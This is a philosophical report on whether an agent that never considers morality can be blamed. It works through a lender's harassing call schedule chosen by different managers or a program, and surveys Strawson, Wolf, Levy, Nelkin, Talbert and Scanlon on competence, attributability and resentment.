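# Whether an agent that never considers morality can be called unethical, and how omission by design differs from malice

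## What is being asked

The theory of moral responsibility is the study of when it is fair to praise or blame someone for what they did. For a long time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, most work in the field was about free will, and whether anyone has it if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. More recent work also examines what a person has to be able to notice and understand before blame makes sense. A hard case is an agent that does harm without considering right, wrong or other people's interests. Such an agent does not defy any rule it had in mind and need not wish anyone ill, so it is unclear whether "unethical" is the right word for it, or what the word would mean.

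A lender, for example, has many customers behind on their payments and needs a schedule that sets whom to call, at what hours and how often. The schedule that recovers the most money includes early and late calls, with another call an hour later if nobody answers. It also distresses people, some of whom lose sleep and come to dread hearing the phone ring. Four different decision-makers might have chosen this schedule.

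- The malicious manager wants the distress. She dislikes people who don't pay and is glad that the calls upset them.
- The indifferent manager has read the complaints and knows what the calls do to people. She gives this no weight in either direction.
- The unthinking manager could have thought of it (she was once in debt herself) and never did. She looked at the recovery figures and chose the highest.
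- The program ranks schedules by money recovered. Its designers gave it no variable for distress.

Philosophers use "representation" for a state inside an agent that stands for something and can affect what the agent does. The malicious manager and the indifferent manager both have a representation of the distress. The unthinking manager has none when she chooses, and the program cannot hold one. The customers get the same calls in all four cases.

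### Four things "unethical" can mean

Someone who calls the lender's schedule unethical may mean that the act was wrong. If harassing a frightened person for money is wrong because of what it does to her, it hardly matters who drew up the schedule. Some moral theories make wrongness depend partly on intention, however, and under those theories the malicious manager may have acted more wrongly than the others. But an act is wrong only if a moral requirement applied to whoever did it, and whether one can apply to a program is part of the dispute. Causing the harm is not enough to show that one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion but may not be morally responsible for it.

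The complaint may instead be that the agent herself is callous or cruel, and that one would not want her in charge of the phone list. That is a judgement of her character and values, and a single schedule might be weak evidence for it.

Is a bad agent also blameworthy, that is, a fitting target of blame and resentment? Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, argues that an agent can be bad without being blameworthy. One of his examples is Phineas Gage, who was sober and hardworking until an explosion sent an iron rod through his skull, and who then became dissolute and anti-social. Levy grants that Gage had become a disagreeable character but denies that he was blameworthy for it, because the injury had damaged his control over his impulses and his sense of which responses were appropriate. Other philosophers disagree. Robert Adams, whom Levy quotes, finds it strange to believe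 that a man's motives are thoroughly selfish and yet say one doesn't blame him, since thinking so poorly of him already looks like unspoken blame.

Whether to punish someone or award compensation is a separate question from whether the person was responsible. Levy points out that a sanction might do enough good to be justified even where the person was not responsible, so justifying the sanction does not establish responsibility. These questions can also be separate in law. The Court of Appeal's *Roberts v Bank of Scotland Plc* (2013) is a real case that resembles the lender's. According to Housing Rights' *Customer awarded damages for harassment by their bank*, the bank's own log recorded 547 calls or attempted calls to one customer in a little over a year, and the court upheld an award of damages. The statute forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment and that a person "knows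 or ought to know" amounts to harassment. On its face, "ought to know" covers the unthinking manager as well as the malicious one, and the test does not depend on what anybody at the bank felt about the customer. Criminal offences can be narrower. The New Law Journal, writing about a 2009 case against British Gas, described one offence of harassing a debtor and another of sending a threatening letter whose purpose is to cause distress. The letter offence would cover the malicious manager, if she wrote letters, but not the other three deciders.

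A yes or no answer to "is it unethical?" will therefore mislead. Someone could think that the program's schedule is wrong and that the lender should be held liable for it, and still think that the program contains no bad or blameworthy agent.

### Three ways of never considering it

"Never considers morality" is about as vague as "unethical". From here on, a moral consideration is a fact that counts morally for or against an act and that the agent weighs in deciding. The agent may think of it in moral terms ("this is wrong") or not ("this will hurt her"). By this definition the indifferent manager has no moral considerations either, because she knows about the distress but doesn't count it against any option.

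An agent may lack moral considerations because it cannot have them, like the program, whose ranking would not change even if complaints piled up in the next office for years. It may be able to have them but not have them, like the unthinking manager. Or someone may have designed the agent, or its decision procedure, to exclude them.

"Cannot" and "could but does not" exclude each other, but "built not to" can combine with either, because it describes how the omission came about. The program cannot consider distress, and its designers made it that way. Suppose a clerk at the same lender has a screen that shows only balances and the best calling hours. She could think about the people she calls, but she doesn't, and whoever designed the screen made sure she would seldom have occasion to. The builder need not be an engineer. Susan Wolf's invented tyrant JoJo, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia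 of Philosophy, grew up under his father, an evil dictator, and the upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. The builder can even be the agent himself, as in Levy's case of people who take a drug to lose control of themselves for a while.

These combinations matter because whether the agent cannot consider morality or simply does not may affect whether to blame it, while how the absence arose may affect whether to blame someone else. *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) isolates the first difference by describing two people who each knowingly injure someone to advance their goals, giving little thought to whether the injury is justified. One had the capacity to see that it was wrong but did not use it, while the other lacked that capacity. They are alike in what they foresaw and in what moved them, so if only one is blameworthy, the unused capacity must explain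 why.

Moral competence is the usual name for the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations, whether or not the agent uses it. Most adults have it, but on the usual view very young children and non-human animals do not. Talbert notes that having it does not guarantee that people will reflect on what they are doing, or get the answer right if they do. The malicious manager, the indifferent one and the unthinking one may all be morally competent.

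In this report, an amoral agent is one without moral considerations, and an immoral agent is one that acts against moral requirements that apply to it. Some people use "immoral" more narrowly, for doing what one believes to be wrong. An agent with no beliefs about wrongness could then never be immoral, and the definition alone would settle the question. The wider definition leaves open whether an agent can be both amoral and immoral. "Amoral" is also ambiguous. Durward (1978), in *Morality and the amoral agent*, applies it both to a person who has little or no concern for other people's well-being and recognises no valid claim on him to have any, and to a person who takes all reasons for action to be radically subjective. The lender's deciders are amoral in that they lack concern, which doesn't require them to hold a theory about reasons.

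Much of the philosophical argument concerns a stock figure, the idealised psychopath. Dana Nelkin, the philosopher whom Talbert is answering, describes a generally rational agent who is constitutionally unable to see another person's pain as a reason not to hurt them. He can take the pain into account only as a means to something else. If he ran the lender's call schedule, he might cut back the calls because distressed customers complained to a regulator and the complaints cost money, but he could not cut them back for the customers' sake. This figure is hypothetical, and people diagnosed with psychopathy are more varied. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes clinical psychopathy as a continuum of traits, including impulsivity and a profound lack of empathy, with a conventional threshold for diagnosis. An argument about the idealised figure therefore applies to actual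 patients only to the extent that they resemble him.

### Resentment, and whom it fits

So far, blame has meant more than a low opinion. The standard account of what more it involves comes from the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), a lecture he gave in 1962, starts from how much people care about what others feel and intend towards them. If a man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt just as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the contempt causes a kind and degree of resentment that the accident does not.

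Resentment is one of the attitudes Strawson called reactive, along with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, defines them as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show towards each other and themselves. Strawson thought these attitudes rest on a demand that other people show some goodwill or regard, or at least no ill will and no "indifferent disregard". People also make this demand on behalf of others, and they make it of themselves. A customer who finds out about the malicious manager resents her. The customer's sister, who owes nobody anything, feels indignation, and the manager may one day feel guilt. Strawson lists indifference alongside malevolence, so the customer also has grounds to resent the indifferent manager, though perhaps less strongly.

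Strawson divides the pleas that ought to soften resentment into two kinds. Some, such as "She didn't know" and "they left her no alternative", give the injured person reason to see the injury differently. The agent is still someone from whom one can demand regard, but it turns out that she did not fall short on this occasion. Other pleas give the injured person reason to see the agent differently, such as "He's only a child", or the plea that he lives in a delusion or is "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense". Following Gary Watson, philosophers now call pleas about the injury excuses and pleas about the agent exemptions.

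Exempting an agent invites what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which one treats the agent as something to manage, cure, train or avoid. This attitude leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not for resentment, and Strawson says that one can fight such a person but not quarrel with him.

The program seems a clear candidate for the objective attitude. A customer may curse it, but the sensible response is to have it changed, and if she resents anyone, it will be the people who wrote or bought it. The idealised psychopath also seems exempt, if Strawson's phrase about moral sense describes him. The unthinking manager is harder to place. "It never occurred to me" sounds like "I didn't know", which is an excuse. But excuses work by showing that the agent's attitude was roughly what others may demand of her, and a manager who plans calls to people in debt without picturing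 the person who answers may not have shown that much regard.

### Attributability and accountability

In a 1996 article, Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own values or judgements. An agent is accountable when others may hold her to moral demands and blame her for failing to meet them.

In Levy's summary, attributability requires little control. Hypnosis or a meddling neuroscientist can break the link between an act and the agent's values, but the agent need not have had any say in acquiring those values. Accountability requires more control because it exposes people to adverse treatment, which raises a question of fairness. The agent must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid breaching the standard, either by meeting it or by staying out of the position in which it applied. A doctor who lacks the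 skill to treat her patients properly is still accountable for harming them if she knew what the job required and could have declined it.

The indifferent manager's schedule is attributable to her because it shows how much she thinks the customers' distress matters. She is also accountable for it if, as seems likely, she could have taken the distress into account and chosen a gentler schedule. If the idealised psychopath had her job, the case for attributing the schedule to him would be much the same, because he too would have judged what mattered and acted on that judgement. His accountability is disputed because he cannot grasp the consideration that should have stopped him.

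For the unthinking manager, the doubt starts earlier, with attributability. Her failure to think of the customers may show how little they matter to her, or only that she was busy. For the program, the more basic doubt is whether a ranking by money recovered amounts to a value or a judgement at all.

Watson concludes that an agent can be cruel but not accountable. T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith think there is only one kind of responsibility, which is attributability.

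The term "moral agent" is ambiguous too. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that it can mean something that has moral obligations, something open to praise and blame, or something that acts competently in moral matters, among other things. An agent might be a moral agent in one of these senses but not in another. Semler defines a moral agent roughly as an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions.

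### Four answers

Philosophers have defended four main views of the agent who never considers morality.

- Wolf, Levy and Nelkin hold that blame requires moral competence, so that an agent who cannot grasp moral reasons is not blameworthy.
- Scanlon, Smith and Talbert hold that disregard for others is enough for blame, whether or not the agent could have understood that the act was wrong; the name for this view is attributionism.
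- Watson holds that such an agent can be bad, and its cruelty really its own, although others cannot hold it to account.
- Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that conduct alone can make an agent good or evil, on criteria for moral agency that Semler calls highly revisionary.

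## The view that blame requires the ability to grasp moral reasons

The main argument for requiring moral competence is that blaming someone who lacks it is unfair. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace developed this argument in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). Like Strawson, he thinks that people hold one another responsible through resentment, indignation and guilt. But feeling resentment doesn't make it appropriate. First Things' *Feeling Good* quotes his proposal to find the conditions of responsibility by asking when our principles of fairness allow us to hold people responsible. According to *Review Of "Responsibility And The Moral Sentiments" By R. J. Wallace* (1995), he concludes that blame is fair only if the person can grasp moral reasons and control her conduct accordingly.

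The argument is roughly that blaming someone burdens them, because it holds them to a demand and treats them as having failed it. It is unfair to burden someone for failing a demand if they could not understand why it should move them. An agent without moral competence cannot understand this, so it is unfair to blame them. The argument does not depend on whether earlier events determined what the agent did, because a person whose every choice has a prior cause may still grasp reasons and act on them.

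An agent that cannot fairly be blamed may still have acted wrongly. *What is an excuse* (2018) ties wrongness to whether anyone could justify the conduct to the people it affects, and excuses to fairness. The conduct may be unjustifiable to them even if the agent bears them no ill will. If the idealised psychopath ran the lender's call schedule, a customer could be right that nobody should have called her at dawn, yet have no fair grounds for resenting him.

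One objection is that this psychopath could have avoided blame. He can read the rule against harassing debtors, he knows that courts enforce it, and he could have obeyed it for that reason alone. A defender of Wallace can answer that people who feel resentment, as Strawson described it, demand regard as well as compliance, and the psychopath is incapable of regard for others.

*Recognizing Constraints on Moral Reasoning and the Fairness of Blame* rejects Wallace's claim that blame unfairly burdens people who cannot respond adequately to reasons, and who are often better described as victims. The burden is hard to identify. The unfairness is clearest when blame comes with punishment or public denunciation. If a customer resents a psychopath but keeps it to herself, she barely burdens him, and fairness to him seems a weak reason for her to stop. If she ought to stop, the reason must be that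 something about him makes resentment the wrong response.

### JoJo and the sanity condition

Susan Wolf argues that responsibility depends on whether an agent's values can respond to what is right and wrong. *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf, 1987) illustrates this with JoJo, a dictator's son who spent his childhood at his father's side, took him as a model, and now sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes.

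Wolf designed the case as a counterexample to what she calls the deep self view. On that view, an agent is responsible for an act if her will governs the act and her deep self governs her will. Her deep self consists of her values or of the desires she most wants to act on. JoJo meets both conditions, but Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, because it is unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently.

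To explain why JoJo is not responsible, Wolf adds a condition of sanity, which she adapts from the legal test for insanity. Being sane in her sense means being able to know right from wrong, and JoJo lacks that ability. The explanation can't be that he did not choose his deep self, because nobody does, and everyone would then be excused. Most people, unlike JoJo, are able to notice when their values are mistaken. Levy makes a similar point about luck. Whether a person is competent enough to be responsible for anything may not be up to them, but if they are competent, they can be responsible for what they then do.

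Wolf also uses this condition to partly excuse slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists whose societies gave them mistaken values that they could not help having. Readers who were willing to excuse JoJo may hesitate to excuse them.

Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, gave students one of three versions of Wolf's story about JoJo and asked how blameworthy he was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Thirty students read each version. The average rating was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when it included the childhood Wolf describes, in a country cut off from the world. In the third version, JoJo also spends a year abroad at 21 and sees rulers who treat their subjects with respect. The average for that version was 4.93, which is not significantly different from 4.77. The upbringing reduced blame, but the average stayed above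 the midpoint of the scale, and no student who read Wolf's version thought JoJo entirely blameless.

This weakens Wolf's claim that the example needs no supporting argument more than it weakens her principle. The students read that JoJo grew up in isolation, but not that he was unable to learn better, and Faraci and Shoemaker suspect that many of them thought he should have worked it out. Faraci and Shoemaker also argue against Wolf that JoJo has ideas, though terrible ones, about what one ought to do, and that moving from "he does not know that torture is wrong" to "he cannot know it" takes a further argument. The fairness argument needs the stronger claim. For a real tyrant, that claim would be very hard to establish, which is one reason philosophers prefer the idealised psychopath, whose inability they can stipulate.

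### Levy's plants

Levy reaches the same conclusion by arguing that responsibility requires control. People cause many things they don't control. Someone crossing a lawn bends thousands of blades of grass without knowing which ones or how, and it would be odd to say she controls what happens to each. If responsibility requires control, and control requires knowing what one is doing, then responsibility requires knowledge. Levy thinks the required knowledge includes moral knowledge, which the psychopath lacks.

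Levy can therefore agree that the psychopath's attitudes are his own and abhorrent, and deny only that they justify blame, as he did with Phineas Gage. Scanlon thinks that such attitudes are enough for blame. He and Levy disagree partly about whether anyone can flout a demand that he does not understand.

To show that ignorance of a moral concern excuses, Levy asks the reader to suppose that plants can be harmed, and that this harm is a moral reason not to kill them or tread on them. Many people would then be causing a great deal of harm, but he thinks they would not be blameworthy for it, provided that their ignorance was not their fault. Later he imagines that future science detects suffering in plants, so that picking a rose may be cruel. In this case, people today have the concept of cruelty but don't know that it applies to roses, and he concludes that they are not responsible for this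 cruelty.

The rose-picker already thinks that suffering counts against an act, and she would presumably stop cutting roses if she learned that they suffer. Her excuse is that she didn't know. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that excuse, including philosophers who think that disregard is enough for blame, because she has shown no disregard for suffering. JoJo is not in her position, because he knows that torture hurts, and neither is the psychopath.

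To make the case resemble the psychopath's, suppose botanists have proved that roses suffer. One gardener accepts the proof but keeps pruning because he cannot see why a rose's suffering should count against pruning. It is much less obvious that he is blameless than that the people in the original example are, since they did not know that roses suffer. Levy would excuse him if he really cannot see why the suffering matters, but the original example does not support that conclusion because it involves only ignorance of the suffering.

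Another version of the example is stronger. Everyone knows that cutting a plant stops it growing. Suppose that this is a serious moral reason against cutting plants, but no human being has ever been able to see why. The gardener then knows all the ordinary facts and is ignorant only of the moral reason, yet blaming him still seems wrong. Levy's earlier passage about treading on plants can be read this way. So ignorance of a moral reason does sometimes seem to excuse.

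The difficulty with this version is that nobody else sees the reason either, so nobody could expect the gardener to see it, whereas almost everyone knows that another person's pain matters. Levy can reply that other people's knowing this doesn't help someone who is unable to learn it. He may be right, but he would be assuming that inability excuses, which is the principle the example was supposed to support.

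Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, gives a case that isolates moral ignorance more cleanly. A psychopath lives in a slave-owning community and breaks one of its rules by failing to help hunt down an escaped slave. His neighbours wrongly think the rule is a moral one, and breaking it gives nobody a good reason to condemn him. If he instead broke a moral rule in a community whose moral rules are correct, Levy argues, nothing would change from his point of view, because he would still be ignoring a local rule that carries no moral weight for him. If he is blameless in the first community, his ignorance seems to excuse him in the second.

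But even the psychopath may see a difference between the two situations. If the rule he breaks in the second community forbids hurting people, he knows that somebody will be hurt, and he can distinguish this from staying at home during a manhunt. He gives the difference no weight, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough to blame him.

Levy's conclusion in this paper is also a matter of degree. He grades acts by their moral content, which depends on what the agent intends and what she sees as relevant. An act done for moral reasons has the most moral content. An act has less if the agent sets aside moral reasons she is aware of, and least if she doesn't register them. Since the psychopath cannot register some of the central reasons against harming people, Levy thinks he deserves much less blame than an ordinary offender, though perhaps still some. Levy acknowledges that he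 assumes, without arguing for it here, that blame should vary with moral content.

### How much an agent must grasp

If blame requires a grasp of moral reasons, it matters what counts as grasping one. The idealised psychopath can learn which acts other people call wrong and predict fairly well when they will be angry. Levy notes that some writers think this is enough for a degree of responsibility, since a person who knows that an act is against the rules knows something relevant about it. He compares the psychopath's knowledge to that of an anthropologist, who may become expert in which acts a community condemns without believing that any of them is wrong.

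In *Holding Psychopaths Responsible*, Matravers examines an earlier version of Levy's argument, from 2007. Levy argues there that psychopaths think harming others is wrong only because it is against the rules, that breaking a mere rule usually deserves far less blame than committing a moral wrong, and that psychopaths are therefore much less responsible for the harm they do. Matravers doubts that the difference between moral and conventional rules matters much in itself.

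He also doubts that anyone can settle the question while staying neutral about what morality is. Followers of Kant connect morality with a kind of practical reasoning, so they will ask whether the psychopath has an intellectual defect. Followers of Hume connect it with emotional responses, so they will ask whether the psychopath can feel sympathy. Aristotelians think that a proper grasp of morality requires both. The idealised psychopath fails on every account by definition, but an actual agent might not. For example, an agent with excellent reasoning and no sympathy might be competent by Kantian standards and incompetent by Humean ones.

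### Nelkin's argument that the psychopath is not cruel

Levy accepts that a psychopath can be a bad person, but Dana Nelkin denies even this in her 2015 paper "Psychopaths, Incorrigible Racists, and the Faces of Responsibility". She argues that a psychopath who hurts people for fun isn't cruel, and that without cruelty or something like it, there is nothing in him to resent.

Nelkin begins with an argument Talbert made in 2008. A psychopath has no concept of moral standing, so he cannot judge that his victim's moral standing is no reason to hold back. But he can judge that her pain is no reason to hold back, and Talbert thinks this judgement already expresses contempt. Nelkin replies that lacking respect for someone is very different from disrespecting her. As an illustration, she borrows Psychlops, a creature Gary Watson invented. Psychlops can judge that a flavour counts in favour of eating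 something, and it can work out how to get tasty food, but it cannot grasp any other kind of consideration. If it ate a man, one could say that it judged his death not to matter. It would certainly have failed to respect him, but nobody would call it contemptuous, and Watson instead calls it "ferocious".

Watson thinks human psychopaths differ from Psychlops. They live among other people as colleagues and relatives, they can deliberately oppose someone's aims, and some enjoy causing pain. Nelkin doesn't think any of this gives them the ability Psychlops lacked, to see another's interests as reasons. Enjoyment of causing pain seems to be the hardest case for her, and she addresses it by considering its opposite.

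Nelkin argues from the example of someone who has no moral understanding but happens to like watching other people have a good time, in the way that he likes beer and car chases. She thinks we would not call him kind, even if he also likes being the cause of their pleasure.

1. Kindness requires doing something for another person's sake.
2. The man who enjoys other people's pleasure cannot do this, since he cannot see their interests as reasons in their own right. So he is not kind, however much good he does.
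3. Cruelty is the counterpart of kindness, so it too should require some moral understanding, and enjoying someone's pain is not enough for it.
4. The psychopath who enjoys other people's pain has no such understanding.
5. So he is not cruel.

Nelkin says that enjoying someone's pain could amount to cruelty if the agent also judged, for example, that the victim's moral standing was not a good enough reason to stop, but the psychopath is unable to make that judgement. The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, at first found the conclusion extremely implausible because taking pleasure in other people's pain seemed to her a clear case of cruelty, but she thought the argument from kindness was the most compelling part of the case.

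Talbert accepts the symmetry for the sake of argument but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He points out that Nelkin's character is rather seedy, and suggests imagining instead a man who enjoys poetry, opera and wine, and loves providing them to others. His pleasures might even tend to make people flourish in the long run. He does none of this for their sake, and people would want more from a husband or a close friend, but it is close to what they hope for from a stranger. Someone helped by a stranger usually remains grateful even if she believes him when he says it was a pleasure. Talbert concludes that something like gratitude fits this man, whether or not "kind" is the right word for him, and that by the same symmetry, something like resentment fits the psychopath who enjoys causing pain.

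Talbert suggests that resentment may involve only the thought that someone has intentionally, and without justification, treated me in a way I did not deserve. That thought can be true of a psychopath. If resentment also involves the thought that the person could have recognised the moral reasons against what he did, it doesn't fit the psychopath, but Talbert thinks a closely related blaming emotion would still fit.

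A defender of Nelkin might answer that being glad of someone's pleasant disposition is less than gratitude. Suppose a manager at the lender spares customers the early calls only because he likes to hear them sounding cheerful. A customer could be pleased that he is like this, and less pleased to learn that he would start calling at dawn if his tastes changed. It is far from clear whether she owes him thanks.

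The third step of Nelkin's argument seems weaker. Nelkin admits that she isn't sure what in cruelty corresponds to acting for someone's sake, and perhaps nothing does. Kindness seems to require concern for the other person, while cruelty may require only wanting her to suffer, which the idealised psychopath can do. Nelkin's distinction between lacking respect and showing disrespect does not depend on the symmetry between kindness and cruelty. It works well for Psychlops but is less persuasive for an agent who knows that his victim is in pain and is pleased about it.

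### What follows for the lender

If the malicious manager is an ordinary adult, she meets every condition that Wallace, Wolf, Levy and Nelkin set. She knows what the calls do to people, can understand why that is a reason not to make them, and makes them anyway. The same is true of the indifferent manager. Nelkin describes this kind of indifference as being aware of something and still not caring, and counts it as a moral vice.

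The verdict changes if either manager is an idealised psychopath. Levy would call the malicious one bad but not blameworthy, or much less blameworthy than she seemed, and Nelkin would say that she isn't even cruel. Yet she would make the same calls and take the same pleasure in them. Talbert finds it hard to believe that the ability to grasp moral reasons could make so much difference when the ordinary manager never used it.

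The program is exempt from blame because it cannot recognize moral reasons, but whoever chose to buy it presumably can, so the program's limits do not excuse them.

Unlike the program, the unthinking manager can grasp moral reasons. If a colleague had asked her what the calls were like for the people who got them, she could have answered and seen why it mattered. The fairness argument does not exempt her, because she can understand and meet the demand. But moral competence is only a necessary condition of blame, and Levy also requires that she knew what she was doing or was at fault for not knowing. The distress never crossed her mind, so whether he would blame her depends on whether she could reasonably have been expected to do something beforehand, such as read the complaints, that would have brought it to her attention.

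## The view that disregard for others is enough for blame

Attributionists deny that blame requires moral competence. In their view, people blame someone for giving too little weight to others' interests, which he can do without any idea that it is wrong. T. M. Scanlon set out the position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Angela Smith developed it in a 2005 article on responsibility for attitudes, and Talbert applied it to psychopaths in *Blame and Responsiveness to Moral Reasons* (2008). If they are right, an idealised psychopath who scheduled the lender's dawn calls would be blameworthy on much the same grounds as any other manager who did so knowingly.

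This claim is about blame and doesn't settle when punishment is fair. As Levy notes, Scanlon accepts that the fairness of a sanction depends partly on whether the person could have avoided it.

### Attitudes that depend on judgements

Scanlon's account starts from what he calls judgement-sensitive attitudes, which an ideally rational person would have when, and only when, she judged that there was sufficient reason for them. Fear is an example, because an ideally rational person who became convinced that spiders are harmless would stop fearing them. A real person may go on fearing spiders while sincerely saying that they aren't dangerous. His fear is still judgement-sensitive because, unlike his height, it is the kind of thing that reasons ought to govern.

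Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, explains why the distinction matters. She argues that to be morally responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it. A manager who is asked why she thinks so little of people in debt has to defend herself, whereas a man who is asked why he is so short can at most offer an explanation. Smith calls this answerability and thinks it is the only kind of moral responsibility. Being answerable does not imply fault, because a manager is as answerable for a considerate schedule as for a harsh one. Criticism is appropriate only if she has violated a moral norm.

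Smith also does not think that more serious blame requires a different kind of responsibility. A husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary, despite her hints, is answerable for how little her tastes matter to him. If he has several affairs, he is answerable in the same sense, but she has reason to be much angrier because he has done something much worse.

On this account, the judgement behind an attitude need not be conscious. Someone may sincerely believe in equality and still treat a job applicant's race as a reason not to hire her, and Smith would hold him answerable for that. This matters for agents who never consider morality, because few of them will have consciously judged that other people don't count. But Smith concedes that no experiment has settled whether quick, unreflective reactions contain judgements about reasons. If they don't, her account covers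 fewer cases of thoughtless behaviour than she supposes.

Levy suspects that the approach draws its appeal from the idea of control, even though it officially does not require control for blame. Scanlon says that our attitudes are in principle "under the control of reason", even if a particular person cannot change a particular attitude. Levy replies that when the steering wheel falls off his car, it doesn't help that cars are controllable in principle. He also argues that if we discovered that most intelligent species in the galaxy could adjust their height by judging that they had reason to, human beings would still not be responsible for their own height.

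The car example is a good objection if judgement-sensitivity is supposed to be a weak form of control, but Smith uses judgement-sensitivity to pick out what a person can sensibly be asked to defend. A human being's height would not reflect his view of anything, whatever other species could do, whereas a psychopath's indifference to pain consists in what he takes to be a reason. It is less clear why someone who can sensibly be asked to defend an attitude is therefore to blame for it. Levy points out that when I ask you to justify a racist attitude, I am partly asking you to reconsider it. You may be responsible for the attitude once I have shown you what is wrong with it, but it doesn't follow that you were responsible before. Asking a psychopath to reconsider also seems futile, so Smith has to say that a demand can make sense even if the person will never see its point.

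Levy's other general complaint is that attributionists leave no room for people who are bad but blameless. Smith thinks there is less room than Levy supposes. Suppose someone calls Joe a coward for not visiting a friend in hospital, and then learns that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. She will probably take the word back, which suggests she had assumed he was answerable for staying away. The example supports Smith about cowardice, but it is much less obvious that people take back "cruel" when they learn that someone is a psychopath. If they don't, this could be because they still think him answerable or because "cruel" does not imply that he is.

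### Flouting a requirement

Scanlon applies his account to people who lack moral understanding. He writes that someone who cannot see why injuring me should count against his act "still holds that this doesn't count against it". In governing himself this way, such a person has "ignored or flouted" requirements that arise from my standing as someone he owes a justification.

Levy, following Watson, objects that people can ignore or flout a requirement only if they grasp it. Ignoring something means refusing to take notice of it, flouting it means expressing contempt for it, and people do both deliberately. A psychopath who doesn't understand what it is to owe someone a justification can challenge that person's standing to receive one only in the sense that a tsunami might.

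Levy seems to be right about the words, but attributionists can do without them. Talbert's 2008 argument, which Nelkin answered by distinguishing a lack of respect from disrespect, relies on a judgement with no moral content. In his reply to her, Talbert restates the argument roughly as follows.

1. The psychopath foresees that his act will hurt someone.
2. He decides what to do by weighing reasons, and he can give weight to many things, such as money, a beer or the risk of arrest.
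3. He goes ahead.
4. So he has judged, at least implicitly, that her pain is no reason to stop.
5. Her pain matters morally to her, so his judgement dismisses something of moral importance, and she can reasonably resent it even though he could not describe it in moral terms.

The argument does not cover a tsunami, because a tsunami does not foresee or weigh anything. Talbert also doubts that the argument covers a creature as simple as Watson's Psychlops, because a human psychopath, unlike Psychlops, reasons about nearly all the same things as other people.

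The fourth step is open to question, because failing to count something as a reason is different from judging that it isn't one. A colour-blind man who buys a green car without being able to tell its colour has not judged that the colour is unimportant. The idealised psychopath, by contrast, knows that his victim is in pain, and he would take her pain into account if it threatened his own interests. When he gives it no weight for her sake, it seems fair to call that a judgement. But he cannot arrive at a different judgement, and Levy thinks this inability excuses him.

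### Two people who knowingly injure you

Talbert tests how much that inability matters to blame by comparing two agents who differ only in moral competence. Suppose both are managers at the lender, and both approve the dawn calls for the money they bring in, foreseeing the distress and not asking whether the money justifies it. One is a psychopath, and nothing a colleague said could have made him attend to the moral reasons. The other is morally competent, and might have seen what was wrong with the plan if a colleague had said the right thing. Talbert doubts that this unused ability could make resentment appropriate towards her alone.

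Nelkin's explanation is that the competent manager is indifferent, whereas the psychopath is only insensitive. Talbert replies that her description of indifference covers two kinds of people. Some grasp the moral facts but don't care enough to act on them. Others could grasp those facts but don't care enough to make the effort, so they act without knowing them. He thinks this leaves her with a dilemma.

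- If blame requires only the ability to grasp moral facts, the competent manager meets the condition. But she was no more aware of rejecting a moral claim than the psychopath was, and it is hard to see how an ability she didn't use could make her decision express more contempt than his.
- If blame requires actually grasping the moral facts, the psychopath is exempt, but so is the competent manager. So are many ordinary wrongdoers, who do not think at the time that what they are doing is wrong. Serious blame would fall mostly on people who act against their own moral judgement.

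Talbert sets aside people who deceive themselves or deliberately avoid finding out, because they may in some sense know what they are rejecting.

Nelkin could answer that not bothering to think about someone already shows how little one cares about her. Talbert accepts something close to this. He allows that, because the competent manager has the ability, we can attribute to her an implicit judgement that the customers' moral standing isn't a good enough reason to stop. The psychopath can judge only that the effects on them are no reason to stop. Talbert calls this a genuine difference but does not think it can justify seriously blaming the manager and exempting the psychopath. The difference may not hold for every competent wrongdoer, because some people fail to think about others when they are exhausted or rushed, and that failure is harder to read as a judgement.

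Wallace's fairness argument is less exposed to the dilemma, because it never relied on the ability being visible in the act. If two employees ignore a safety notice that neither has read, and one of them can't read the language it is in, it would be fair to reproach only the other, although the ability to read played no part in what either of them did. An unused ability can therefore matter to fairness even if it expresses nothing. An attributionist can accept this but deny that the managers' case is similar. The employees' fault, if they have one, is that they didn't read the notice, and it is unfair to demand reading from someone who is unable to do it. The managers' fault is that they knew they would distress people and treated that as unimportant, which both of them did.

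Someone who relies on the unused ability also has to explain what that ability is. Hieronymi (2007), in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame*, discusses a puzzle of Watson's about how to distinguish recklessness and weakness of will from compulsion. A similar puzzle arises for the competent manager. She did not see what was wrong with the calls, and we need a further reason to say that she could have seen it that morning, when she was thinking only about the recovery figures. She had seen such things on other occasions, which is evidence of a general ability. That may be all that Nelkin needs, but it leaves open whether the manager could have used the ability then.

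A more radical reply is that Talbert's two agents could not exist. Both sides assume that someone can be good at reasoning about what to do and have no grasp of moral reasons. *Responsibility status of the psychopath* rejects this assumption, arguing that rational self-governance already involves a grasp of moral reasons. If so, the psychopath would be worse than the competent manager at governing himself in general, and moral competence would not be the only difference between them. This may well be true of actual psychopaths, but as an objection to the thought experiment it requires a substantial theory of practical reason, which the Humeans Matravers describes would reject.

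### What resentment is about

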